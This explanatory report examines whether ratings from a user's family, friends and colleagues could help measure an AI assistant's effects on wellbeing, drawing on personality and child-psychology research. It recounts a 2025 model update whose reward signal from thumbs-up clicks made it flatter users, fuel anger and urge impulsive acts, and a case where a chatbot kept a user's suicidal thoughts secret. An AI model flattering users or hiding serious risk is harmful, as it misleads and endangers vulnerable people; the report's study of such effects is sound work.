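# Using reports from family and friends to evaluate an AI assistant's effect on its users

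## What assistants are measured by now, and what an informant report would add

In an informant report, someone who knows a person, such as a partner, parent, friend or colleague, answers set questions about how that person has been acting and feeling, or rates them on a scale. Psychologists and clinicians have long collected these reports alongside people's own answers. A company that runs an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude could do the same by asking someone close to a user how that user has been since starting to use the assistant.

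More than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Some rely on it for company or deeply personal advice, and judging whether that does them good means looking at their lives as well as the software. Developers and researchers now try to assess this with engagement metrics (records of use, such as time spent, return visits and thumbs-up ratings), self-report (users' own answers about their state, behaviour or use) and transcript analysis (software that checks conversations for signs of harm, reliance or distress).

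| Measure | What goes in | What comes out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement metrics | Time spent, return visits, retention, ratings of replies | Averages that a developer can compare between two versions of a model | Why people come back, and what the time replaces |
| Self-report | The user's answers to a questionnaire | Scores for loneliness, dependence and the like | Anything the user has not noticed or would rather not admit |
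| Transcript analysis | The text of conversations | The share of conversations or messages that a classifier flags | Whatever the user never types or says to the assistant |
| Informant report | Answers from someone who knows the user | Ratings of the user's behaviour, mood and relationships | The conversations themselves, and feelings the user hides |

### Ratings that favoured the wrong model

Engagement metrics are easy to collect and arrive quickly, so they influence a company's decision about whether to release a model. In April 2025 they misled OpenAI about an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the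 company added a signal for this update based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had run its usual checks before release. The model did well on the test sets. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new model and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it gave the A/B results more weight than the testers' concerns. It completed the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI's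 first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The A/B test correctly showed that users liked the model. But a thumbs-up only records what a user thought of a reply at the moment of reading. A man can be very pleased with a reply that encourages him to send his brother a furious message, and the data won't show whether the brothers are still speaking a month later.

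Informant reports probably would not have saved OpenAI from this mistake, though. The update was live for only a few days, which gave a spouse little time to notice much, and the remedy OpenAI chose, a sycophancy test before launch, is faster and cheaper than a survey of relatives. The case for informants depends on harms that develop more slowly or that nobody has yet thought to test for. Some relatives had started speaking up without being asked. Techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong* cites a Rolling Stone report about people who said their loved ones believed they had "awakened" ChatGPT bots, a pattern that predated the update.

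### What users say about themselves

Questionnaires reveal more about a user's life than clicks do. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used them in a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which paired a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) with a type of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). The four outcomes were loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (compulsive or excessive) use.

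After controlling for time spent, people who used either voice ended the month less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. Those advantages faded among participants who talked for longer each day. Across all conditions, people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. But Fang and colleagues randomised the kind of chatbot and not the hours, so lonelier people may simply talk for longer. They also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and socialising both fell over the month, and they concede that holidays or the season could explain this.

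Most participants were also light users. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. Emotional dependence was 1.45 after the first week, on a scale that starts at 1. A trial like this has little serious harm to find, whoever answers the questions. Still, it is odd that the socialising scale covers contact with family and friends but nobody asked the family and friends, who know their side of it.

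A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), gives a reason to want a second source. It reports 4,076 survey responses from users of ChatGPT's voice mode, some sampled at random and some "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. The two groups gave similar answers, but their conversations differed more clearly, with signs of emotional involvement generally more common among the power users. Phang and colleagues warn that surveys may capture how users see themselves more than what they do, although survey answers and conversation data did correlate.

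### What the transcripts hold

Phang and colleagues had a language model answer 25 questions about the conversations, such as whether the assistant had called the user by a pet name. The model started with five broad questions, on loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence, and the program skipped the narrower questions if the answer to every relevant broad one was no. The team made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations without a human reading any of them. They then calculated, for each user, the proportion of conversations in which the answer to each question was yes. Phang and colleagues offer these proportions as descriptive statistics and expect some errors on individual chats.

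OpenAI has since used transcripts to estimate how many users show signs of serious trouble. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports that the analysis found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users in a given week, explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent in 0.15%, and possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07%. At 900 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.35 million people. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect and measure.

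Even a perfect classifier could use only what is in the conversation. It would flag someone who has given up football practice to talk to a chatbot if he mentioned it, but probably not otherwise. Transcripts also make it hard to separate the assistant's effect on people from differences in who chose to use it. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, most of the emotional signs appeared between three and ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. When Fang and colleagues assigned the mode at random, text conversations were more emotional. The two analyses counted somewhat differently, but much of the gap in ordinary traffic probably came from who chose voice and what they used it for.

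### Companionship on Character.AI

People use Character.AI to chat with invented personas, such as fictional heroes, therapists and romantic partners. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the site and invited them to donate their chat histories. When asked for one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbot in a few keywords. Of the 237 who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' classifier counted as companionship.

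Those figures rise partly because the questions differed, not only because people do more than they admit. The first question allowed a single answer, so people who came mainly for fun but also valued the company couldn't report both. The second, as printed in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, offered "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples, and two of those four words count as companionship. The 92.9% figure counts donors with at least one companionship chat, which is easy to reach when donors gave about 20 sessions each on average, especially on a site full of role-play. Another figure in the paper looks wrong. It puts the share with a companionship chat at 47.8% among donors who had not named companionship as their main use. That fits with 92.9% overall only if more than four-fifths of donors had named it, yet the supplement finds no link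 between naming it and donating.

Still, nearly half of the people who did not choose companionship as their main reason later described the chatbot in companionship terms. A single tick-box question misses a good deal, but researchers can learn some of what it misses by asking users differently, without turning to an informant.

A fifth of the sample donated chat logs. To donate, a participant had to install a browser extension, export the logs and upload them, for a $20 bonus. Participants chose which conversations to share and could black out passages first. According to the supplement's regression, people were likelier to donate if they had used the site for longer, were single, disclosed more to chatbots and had lower wellbeing. According to the supplement's text, donors used chatbots more intensively than non-donors, but according to its table, they used them less intensively. The transcripts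 therefore lean towards people who confide in chatbots and feel worse than average, which may well inflate the amount of companionship in them, while the option to withhold chats has the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for who donates with a statistical model based on length of use, gender, age and relationship status, but it did not include disclosure or wellbeing.

An informant study would probably have an unrepresentative sample, because users who let a researcher contact their family or friends are unlikely to be typical. A developer can avoid this problem when it studies transcripts, because it has them for all its users.

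The same survey shows that usage can be a misleading measure of wellbeing. People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing (a regression coefficient of 0.27), while people who used them mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing (−0.48). A company that tracked only intensity would have missed the negative association. Neither figure establishes cause, because Zhang and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, and unhappy people may turn to chatbots for company.

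### Wellbeing in system cards

Developers usually publish a system card with each model, which describes their safety tests and now regularly covers wellbeing. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced an evaluation for emotional reliance, in which a language model checks whether ChatGPT's replies break company policy on unhealthy dependence or attachment. A month later, with GPT-5.1, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release review. Scores on such tests can rise quickly. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that one update to GPT-5 raised compliance on emotional reliance from 50% to 97%.

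The tests have since become more realistic. For *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI ran long conversations with simulated users who pressed the model and adapted to its answers, then measured the share of the model's messages that stayed within policy. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961 on emotional reliance. On self-harm it scored 0.901, a statistically significant drop from the 0.967 scored by the model it replaced. However, OpenAI saw no rise in undesirable responses when it tried the new model on live traffic, and said it would investigate the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better scores than GPT-5.6 Sol's on emotional reliance among under-18s and on conversations where signs of self-harm emerge gradually.

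Anthropic, the developer of Claude, similarly tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on how it handles requests that touch on user wellbeing. With Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it found that some replies to users who talked about suicide and self-harm had got worse, and it largely addressed this by rewriting the standing instructions the models receive on claude.ai. Another Anthropic card also covers disordered eating, and its post on protecting users' wellbeing focuses on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy.

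All of these evaluations grade what the model writes. This is useful, and a developer can do it before anyone is harmed. But a score of 0.961 measures only the model's messages, and it would be the same whether users were doing well or badly. None of the evaluations described here uses reports from people who know the user. The closest thing is a "trusted contact" feature that OpenAI announced in February 2026, which lets adult users designate another person. OpenAI presented it as a safety feature, not a measurement tool, but it suggests that asking users to name someone is feasible.

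### What someone close to the user might know

Suppose a man in his forties spends three hours a night working out a business idea with an assistant. The usage log shows that he returns every night and clicks thumbs-up. On a questionnaire, he rates his mood and sense of purpose highly. A classifier built to detect loneliness and distress is run on his conversations, which are about market sizes and logo designs. His wife knows that he sleeps four hours a night, has borrowed against the house and no longer takes his brother's calls.

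The case is invented, and a classifier built to look for grandiose plans might well catch it. The loan and the unanswered calls are harder to detect, because he may never mention them. His wife can also say whether he was always like this, because she remembers him from two years ago, whereas the developer's records start with his first login.

She may be wrong about a lot. She has not read the chats, she may attribute the sleeplessness to his job, and if she already dislikes the assistant, she may blame it for marital problems it didn't cause. What does a person in her position know that logs, questionnaires and transcripts don't record, and how much of it could a developer rely on?

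## What people close to a user can and cannot see

For decades, personality psychologists have compared people's ratings of themselves with other people's ratings of them, checking both against measures such as recorded behaviour, test scores or grades. Whose ratings are more accurate depends on the trait. A wife may be a poor judge of how anxious her husband feels but a good judge of how often he sees his friends.

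### The asymmetry model

The psychologist Simine Vazire proposed the self-other knowledge asymmetry model to explain this pattern. *Who Knows What About a Person* (Vazire, 2010) argued that two properties of a trait determine who judges it better. The first is observability, or how far the trait shows in behaviour that others can see. Anxiety is low in observability, and people should judge their own anxiety better than their friends do because they feel it directly and can hide it. The second is evaluativeness, or how strongly people regard the trait as good or bad. Intelligence is high in evaluativeness, and people have so much at stake in judging their own that their friends should judge it better.

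Vanity explains only some of the errors in self-ratings. In a piece for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire explained that some people overrated themselves on such traits and others underrated themselves, so their self-views had almost no relation to reality.

To test the model, Vazire had 165 people rate themselves, and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them. The rating form covered 40 traits, according to WashU's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010). To measure each trait without relying on anyone's opinion, she used laboratory tasks, which she describes in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge*. For anxiety, participants gave a speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Coders then watched videos of the speeches for signs such as nervous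 hand and mouth movements.

Vazire found that people rated their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends rated them, while friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity. She found no difference on assertiveness and talkativeness, which anyone can observe, although she had argued that friends would be more accurate about visible behaviour. *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, part of a W. W. Norton personality textbook, reports that in an older experiment, however, acquaintances predicted people's behaviour in the laboratory better than the people themselves did in nearly every comparison.

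Two traits of each kind are few to base a general theory on, and later results fit it only partly. Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, tested 448 Austrian pupils aged about 14 or 18 on six abilities and had two classmates rate each pupil. Among the 14-year-olds, only classmates could judge a pupil's verbal ability, which fits the model. But pupils and classmates could both judge numerical ability and creativity, though Vazire had found that friends judged creativity better. Only the pupils themselves could judge how well they managed their own emotions. So, at least for abilities, a trait's evaluativeness alone doesn't determine who judges it best.

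### Four days of recordings

In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl (2008) compared people's ratings of themselves, and ratings by people who knew them, with what they did in daily life rather than in laboratory tasks. They recruited 80 undergraduates, of whom 79 finished, and asked each to name three people who knew them well, if possible a closest friend, a parent and a romantic partner. About three-quarters of these informants replied, without payment. Students and informants rated, from 1 to 7, how much the student did various things compared with the average person.

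The students also wore a small audio recorder from Friday to Tuesday. It switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and they couldn't tell when. This produced about 300 usable recordings per student, and research assistants noted what they heard, such as talking, laughing or a television. This gave Vazire and Mehl 20 behaviours to compare with the ratings. They measured accuracy as a correlation, which is 0 when ratings have no linear relation to the recorded behaviour and 1 when they match it perfectly.

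| Behaviour | Students' own ratings | Informants' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Spending time with other people | .14 | .36 |
| Talking one-on-one | −.06 | .25 |
| Attending class | .07 | .33 |
| Using a computer | .29 | .31 |
| Watching television | .55 | .39 |
| Arguing | .28 | −.05 |
| Crying | .18 | .16 |
| Average of all 20 behaviours | .26 | .26 |

On average, self-ratings and informants' ratings were equally accurate. The 61 people whom Vazire and Mehl asked beforehand had expected self-ratings to be more accurate for every behaviour except laughing. The informants did this well even though many were parents or friends from home who didn't live near the student that summer.

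Students and their informants were also partly right about different things. Vazire and Mehl found that adding informants' ratings to students' own explained another 4% of the differences between students on average, and adding self-ratings to informants' ratings gained the same amount. The gains are small, but four days of scattered recordings are only a rough measure of how someone lives, which limits how accurately any rating can predict them.

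For time spent with other people, the gain from informants was 13%. This is encouraging for research on AI assistants, because Fang and colleagues relied only on users' own reports of how much they socialised. The informants' advantage over self-ratings (.36 against .14) narrowly missed statistical significance, but it exceeds the .15 gap that, according to Neubauer and colleagues, Vazire later treated as substantial. The study had 79 students, so it could reliably detect only large differences between the two kinds of rating.

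A recorder also can't hear loneliness or worry. The study therefore says little about the feelings that developers most often ask users about.

### Which relationships help

Some informants know much more than others. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) is a meta-analysis of personality ratings from 263 samples containing more than 44,000 people. It measured how well raters agreed with each other and with the person they rated, and how well their ratings predicted what that person later did.

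Connelly and Ones found that family members' ratings of emotional stability, which covers worry and self-doubt, correlated .43 with people's own ratings, compared with .33 for friends, .14 for work colleagues and .08 for strangers. Extraversion is easier to see, and even strangers' ratings of it correlated .22 with people's own. They conclude that intimacy matters far more than how often two people meet. A colleague who sits beside a user every day may know little more about that user's worries than a stranger does.

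Agreement with the user doesn't prove that a report is accurate. A husband may agree with his wife about her worries because she has told him about them, and then his report repeats hers. But being told is often the only way he could know about hidden feelings.

Spouses' ratings matched people's self-ratings more closely than parents' ratings did (.43 against .34 on emotional stability, and .50 against .36 on extraversion). Connelly and Ones suggest that parents may see their children too favourably, know less about their private lives, or still picture them as they were when younger. The parents in these studies were mostly rating undergraduates, who may have been changing quickly. An informant who has known a user for a long time can therefore miss a recent change.

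Raters often disagreed with each other too. Correlations between two raters generally fell between .30 and .45, and Connelly and Ones calculate that a reliability of .80, a common standard for a dependable measure, would require five to ten raters per person. Extra raters helped less when Vazire and Mehl compared ratings with recorded behaviour. The average accuracy was .23 for a single friend and .26 for all the informants together. A developer will rarely get ten people to report on one user, and a single report is a weak basis for deciding that a particular user is in trouble. However, random errors largely cancel out in an average over thousands of users.

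The best evidence that informants add information comes from outcomes that neither they nor the people they rate control directly. Connelly and Ones found that a single informant's rating of a student's conscientiousness correlated .41 with grades, after correction for errors in the grades. Two earlier meta-analyses found correlations of .25 and .18 for self-ratings. The comparison is a little unfair because the self-ratings came from different studies and some informants may have known how the student was doing at school. Ratings of extraversion predicted grades best when they came from people such as school principals and interviewers. Ratings from friends and classmates were much less predictive, and sometimes pointed in the wrong direction.

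Health researchers have found similar results. Vazire and Mehl describe a study in which spouses' ratings of patients' hostility were associated with the severity of calcium deposits in the patients' heart arteries, while patients' ratings of their own hostility were not. In another study, spouses' confidence in how well patients with heart failure could cope predicted survival over four years, even after the researchers took the patients' own confidence into account.

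### Predictions for an assistant's effects

The table below applies the model and these findings to eight effects that an assistant might have on a user. Its entries are predictions, because none of the studies above involved an AI assistant.

| Possible effect | Who should see it better | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | The user | It is a feeling, and people can be lonely in a full house |
| Low mood | The user | Others may see tears or listlessness, but a user can hide both |
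| Withdrawal | People who used to see the user | They know about the unanswered calls and missed visits |
| Poor sleep | Someone in the same home for the hours, the user for how rested they feel | A partner can see a light on at 3 a.m. but can't feel the tiredness |
| Irritability | Probably the people on the receiving end | It shows in behaviour, and few people like to admit to it |
| Grandiose beliefs | Anyone the user tells about them | The user thinks the beliefs are true and so has nothing to report |
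| Declining skill | A teacher or colleague who sees work done without the assistant | Ability is highly evaluative, and the assistant can hide the decline |
| Dependence | The user for the urge, people at home for what it displaces | Users know how much they want to return, but may play down the cost |

The row on withdrawal has the most direct support, from recordings of the time students spent with other people. The row on sleep has no comparable evidence because the students took their recorders off at night.

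It is harder to say whose reports of irritability to trust. The heart study favours spouses' reports, but the students knew better than their informants how much they argued. Only 0.2% of the recordings contained arguments, and many informants lived too far away to hear the students argue, so the heart study seems the better guide for couples who live together. Raters also differ more on agreeableness than on most other traits. Connelly and Ones suspect that ratings of agreeableness partly reflect how much the rater likes the person. A wife might call her husband irritable because she resents the hours he spends with a chatbot.

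The closest evidence on grandiose beliefs comes from research on military recruits. Vazire and Mehl cite work in which adding other people's ratings of recruits' personality disorders to the recruits' own answers often improved predictions of outcomes such as early discharge. The researchers attributed this to people with these disorders often being unaware of them. Someone who lacks this awareness can answer a questionnaire honestly but incorrectly.

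Whether other people can judge a user's skill better than the user can depends on the skill. *Believing in one's abilities*, which reviews several studies of the same six abilities that Neubauer and colleagues tested, reports that other people often judged verbal intelligence better than the person did, while people knew more than others did about their own emotional abilities. A colleague might therefore notice that someone's writing has got worse before the writer does, provided the colleague sees drafts that the assistant hasn't polished.

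Research on alcohol suggests why users might be slow to recognise their dependence on a chatbot. The W. W. Norton textbook describes a study of male veterans with alcohol problems, who tended at first to blame a relapse on a stressful day or a fight with a spouse. Over time, they became more likely to see it as part of a long-standing pattern. A chatbot user might likewise explain each late night separately, while someone at home who has seen many of them might notice the pattern.

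Two cautions apply to the whole table. First, the model describes stable differences between people, such as who is more anxious than whom, whereas a harmful assistant would change a person over time. Second, an informant who correctly sees a change may blame the wrong cause, so a developer would have to compare users who received different versions of the assistant to find out what caused it.

### What people hide

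In the autumn of 2024, Sophie Rottenberg, 29, had recently left a job in public health policy and was looking for work. She stayed in touch with her parents, who knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). She was also seeing a therapist in person. She did not tell her parents, her friends or the therapist that she was thinking about suicide.

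Rottenberg confided in ChatGPT, which she had prompted to act as a therapist called Harry, keep everything private and not refer her to professionals or other outside help, according to WKBW. After she died by suicide, her mother, Laura Reiley, searched her text messages, search history and journals for an explanation. RNZ's *'The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note'* reports that the conversations came to light about six months after the death, when Rottenberg's best friend asked to look at her laptop. Reiley gave NPR nearly 1,800 pages of them (Chatterjee, 2026).

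If Rottenberg's parents had filled in an informant questionnaire that autumn, they would probably have reported the anxiety and the poor sleep. They would not have reported the suicidal thoughts, however carefully the questions were worded, because they didn't know about them. Software that checked the transcripts could have found those thoughts. For this kind of harm, family reports are a poor substitute for transcript analysis, and a reassuring answer could badly mislead a developer that relied on them.

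This case points to a problem that personality research never had to deal with, though one case can't show how often people confide in a chatbot and nobody else. Friends and relatives learn about someone's inner life largely from what that person tells them. The more a user confides in an assistant instead of them, the less they will know about how the user feels. Informants might then report fewer worries about heavy users because they have heard less from them. A developer comparing two versions of an assistant could conclude that the version that drew users away from their families was safer.

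Questions about visible behaviour depend less on whether family and friends know that the person uses a chatbot. A father can report that his daughter has stopped coming to dinner without knowing that she uses one.

### Distance and kindness

People behave differently in different settings, even when they aren't hiding anything. W. W. Norton's *Personality Data* points out that a person's closest acquaintances see them in only one or a few of those settings. A colleague sees a user mostly at work, a partner sees them mostly in the evening, and a parent in another city may only hear from them in a weekly phone call, when even a user who is struggling can sound cheerful.

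Living with someone helps people judge their personality, but apparently only at close quarters. In Connelly and Ones's analysis, roommates' ratings of conscientiousness correlated .44 with people's own, compared with .24 for people who lived in the same house or dormitory but were not roommates. Agreement also takes time to develop. They describe a study of new roommates who had been strangers, whose ratings on most traits agreed only modestly with people's own after two weeks and much better after 15. Users who live alone and see few people may be most at risk if an assistant makes isolation worse, and a developer would struggle to find anyone to ask about them.

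Informants who see only part of a user's life can be too optimistic about it as well as uninformed. In the recorder study, informants rated students as spending more time with other people than the students reported (4.60 against 4.14 on the seven-point scale). One likely reason is that friends don't see the time a student spends alone.

Friends and family may also rate a user too kindly. Users would normally choose who reports on them, as the students did, and people tend to choose someone who likes them. According to the National Humanities Center essay, friends and family in Vazire's research consistently rated participants more favorably than the participants rated themselves. Their ratings were still better than the self-ratings at distinguishing the most intelligent or creative participants from the least.

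Kind informants will lead a developer to underestimate how many users are doing badly. Their kindness matters less when the developer is checking whether users of one version are doing worse than users of another, as long as informants are equally kind in both groups. Vazire and Mehl told students that they would never see their informants' ratings, which removes one reason for informants to be polite.

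Secrecy doesn't help if the assistant affects whom the user chooses. If the man with the business plan is asked to name someone who knows him well, he might pass over his brother and his wife and choose a friend who thinks the business is a great idea.

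## How to read disagreement between informants and users

Suppose the man with the business plan does name his wife. She rates him as sleepless, short-tempered and cut off from his friends, while he rates himself as happier than he has been in years. Psychologists call a difference between two people's reports about the same person an informant discrepancy. Most of what they know about these discrepancies comes from children's mental health, where clinicians and researchers routinely ask parents, teachers and the children themselves the same questions.

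### How often two reports agree

Different people's reports of the same child's problems have shown low agreement for decades. *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques* (De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues, 2022) describes two meta-analyses, one of 119 studies published between 1960 and 1986 and one of 341 studies published between 1989 and 2014. Both found an average correlation of .28 between two people's reports. In the later one, the average was .25 for inner problems such as anxiety and .30 for outward behaviour such as aggression, according to *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children* (Pedersen, Jozefiak and colleagues, 2021). A mother and father, who see the child in the same setting, agreed more than a parent and a teacher did.

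Squaring .28 gives about .08, so one report accounts for only 8% of the variation in the other. This matters most when a researcher uses reports to pick out individuals. Imagine 1,000 teenagers and their parents, and a researcher who flags the 100 highest scores on the teenagers' questionnaire and the 100 highest on the parents'. If the scores follow a bell curve (strictly, a bivariate normal distribution) and correlate .28, the flags fall roughly like this:

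| | Parent's report flags the teenager | Parent's report does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Teenager's own report flags them** | 21 | 79 |
| **Teenager's own report does not** | 79 | 821 |

Chance alone would put 10 teenagers in the top-left cell, so the two reports are related. But about four in five teenagers flagged by a parent's report are not flagged by their own.

The table also helps explain a finding from ASEBA, which publishes a widely used set of questionnaires with matching forms for parents, teachers and young people. Its *Parent-Youth and Parent-Teacher Agreement on Children’s Mental Health Problems in Many Societies* reports that people disagreed much more often about who had clinically high scores than about who was in the normal range. This is partly because most people are in the normal range, so two reports will usually agree about them even if neither is very good.

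The same research covered 27,861 young people in 25 societies. As groups, parents and young people gave high and low ratings to much the same problems (a correlation of .85), but within a single family the correlation between their answers was only .33. Parents and teenagers may agree that arguing is generally more common than stealing, while a parent and their own teenager disagree about whether that teenager steals.

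Adults and the people who know them agree somewhat better. In *Collateral Reports and Cross-Informant Agreement about Adult Psychopathology in 14 Societies*, Rescorla, Achenbach and colleagues compared 8,302 adults' answers with those of someone who knew them, and the correlations averaged .47. At that correlation, 31 of the 100 people flagged by one report in the example above would also be flagged by the other. They found that in every society, one person often reported serious problems when the other did not. Both people filled out matching questionnaires. In studies where the two forms asked about different things, the correlation averaged about .30, according to ASEBA's *Multiple Informants Are Needed to Assess Adult Psychopathology*.

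A researcher should therefore expect the man and his wife to disagree, and their disagreement alone is little evidence of which of them is right.

### Error and bias

Disagreement can come from random error, as when people misread questions, guess, or answer on a bad day. Data from Charamut, Racz and colleagues (2022), *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health*, give a rough idea of how much this matters. In the study, 134 American adolescents and their parents filled in matching questionnaires, and their scores on one measure of social anxiety correlated .39. The questionnaire was highly consistent, meaning that people who scored high on one item tended to score high on the rest (.93 for adolescents and .95 for parents, where 1 is perfect). A standard correction for inconsistency divides the correlation by the square root of the product of these two figures, which gives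 .39 ÷ √(.93 × .95) = .41. Careless or confused answers to individual items therefore explain very little of the gap. The correction does not account for errors that affect a whole questionnaire, such as those made by a parent who fills it in after an argument.

Another explanation is that one reporter is biased. According to the depression-distortion hypothesis, parents who are depressed notice and remember more of a child's bad behaviour, and so report too many problems. Several studies fit this idea:

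- Martinez, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Diverging perspectives on emerging mental health symptoms*, analysed reports on 11,832 young people in the United States and found that caregivers with more depressive symptoms gave higher ratings of the young person's problems.
- In *Does Mother–Child Interaction Mediate the Relation Between Maternal Depressive Symptoms*, mothers with more depressive symptoms reported more problems in their children, but the children did not report more depressive symptoms themselves.
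- Depression runs in families, so a depressed mother might simply have a more troubled child. *The effects of maternal depression on their perception* reduced this problem by studying 222 children whom Finnish families had adopted from abroad. The mothers' depressive symptoms still affected how far their reports differed from the children's.

None of these findings proves that the mothers were wrong. Booth, Moreno-Agostino and Fitzsimons (2023), in *Parent-adolescent informant discrepancy on the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire*, point out that a parent's distress can cause distress in a child, and vice versa. A parent who has been depressed may also be quicker to recognise the signs in a child. In their British data, distressed parents' reports matched the adolescents' own reports more closely than other parents' did.

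That result could mean that distressed parents judged their children more accurately, but it doesn't prove it. Parents in the study generally reported fewer problems than their children did, so anything that raised a parent's rating would have narrowed the gap, whether the parent noticed more problems or took a gloomier view. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a third source, such as recorded behaviour or a later diagnosis.

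There is also evidence against any general effect of parents' depression. *Longitudinal Linkages Between Parent-Child Discrepancies in Reports on Parental Autonomy Support* found no association between parents' depressive symptoms and how far they disagreed with their children. However, those reports were about how much the parents supported the child's independence, and low mood may distort parents' views of their support less than their views of the child's problems.

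A developer studying AI assistants could ask informants about their own mood and their opinion of chatbots, then check whether either predicted their ratings.

### When both reports are right

People also disagree because they see different things. A boy may fight with his parents every evening and behave well at school, so his mother and his teacher can give different reports that are both accurate. Psychologists call this situational specificity. Charamut and colleagues describe a study that tested this idea by observing children. When a parent reported disruptive behaviour and the teacher didn't, the child was very likely to be disruptive with the parent but not with other adults.

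Even two people in the same home can see different things. *Direction and magnitude of mother–father discrepancies in ADHD symptom ratings* advises that when parents disagree about a child's inattention, clinicians ask which parent supervises the homework.

Some disagreements help predict what happens next. Martinez and colleagues describe a study of adolescents entering inpatient psychiatric care. When caregivers reported more anxiety and low mood in the adolescents than the adolescents themselves reported, the adolescents were more likely to be suicidal on admission and to receive intensive treatment. The treatment finding is weaker, since hospital staff may have acted on what the caregivers told them. In another study they describe, young people's own reports were better for detecting a current episode of depression, while caregivers' reports were better for predicting future ones. Similarly,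 the man with the business plan might be right that he feels well now, and his wife might also be right to worry about the spring.

The Operations Triad Model gives names to these possibilities. It covers three patterns, which the table below applies to a user and an informant.

| Pattern | What it means | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Converging operations | The reports agree and support the same conclusion | A user says he has stopped seeing friends, and so does his sister |
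| Diverging operations | The reports disagree because of something real about the person | A user is cheerful at work, where a colleague sees him, and withdrawn at home |
| Compensating operations | The reports disagree because of a flaw in the measurement | The user and his wife answered differently worded questions, or she rates everything about him harshly |

The labels are useful only if a researcher can tell the second pattern from the third. Once the reports are in, a researcher can explain almost any disagreement as a real difference between settings. *The contribution of parent and youth information to identify mental health disorders* therefore recommends that clinicians predict how the reports will agree or differ and then test the prediction directly. For the user who is cheerful at work, a developer might predict that a second colleague would also find him cheerful and that his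 flatmate would not. *German Parents and Educators of Two to Four-Year-Old Children as Informants* says that researchers may leave out a whole group of informants if it turns out to be unreliable and inaccurate.

Agreement between two reports can also be misleading. The informant may be repeating what the user said, or something else may have influenced both reports. *Psychological Symptoms in Children with Radioulnar Synostosis*, a small study of children with a forearm condition, found a correlation of .80 between parents' and children's reports of symptoms, but warns that something in the family, such as a parent's distress, could have influenced both.

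### The satellite model

If disagreement reflects both the setting and the person reporting, a researcher might try to separate the two by choosing informants carefully. Kraemer and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2003. They compared informants to the satellites a GPS receiver uses to find its position, where several satellites in the same place are little better than one.

In the satellite model, informants differ in context (where they see the person) and in perspective (whether they are reporting on themselves or on someone else). For a user of an AI assistant, the simplest version needs three reports: one from the user, one from someone who sees them at home, such as a partner, and one from someone who sees them elsewhere, such as a colleague. A mother-in-law who lives with the user could not replace the colleague, because she and the partner both see the user at home.

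The researcher then runs a principal components analysis, which turns the three reports into three new scores that don't correlate with each other. Each new score is a weighted sum of the reports. Charamut and colleagues carried out what they describe as the first test of whether these scores measure what they are supposed to. The adolescents in their study, who were 14 or 15, gave a speech and talked to research staff who played the part of unfamiliar teenagers. Untrained strangers watched the videos and filled in the same six questionnaires as the adolescents and parents. For one of the social anxiety questionnaires, the three reports correlated with the new scores as follows:

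| New score | Adolescent | Parent | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | .79 | .74 | .68 |
| Context | −.15 | −.49 | .71 |
| Perspective | −.59 | .46 | .19 |

An adolescent has a high trait score if everyone rates them as anxious. The context score is high if the stranger saw more anxiety than the parent did, and the perspective score is high if other people saw more anxiety than the adolescent reported. The perspective score would be the most useful one in a study of AI assistants, since researchers could use it to find users whose problems are clearer to other people than to themselves.

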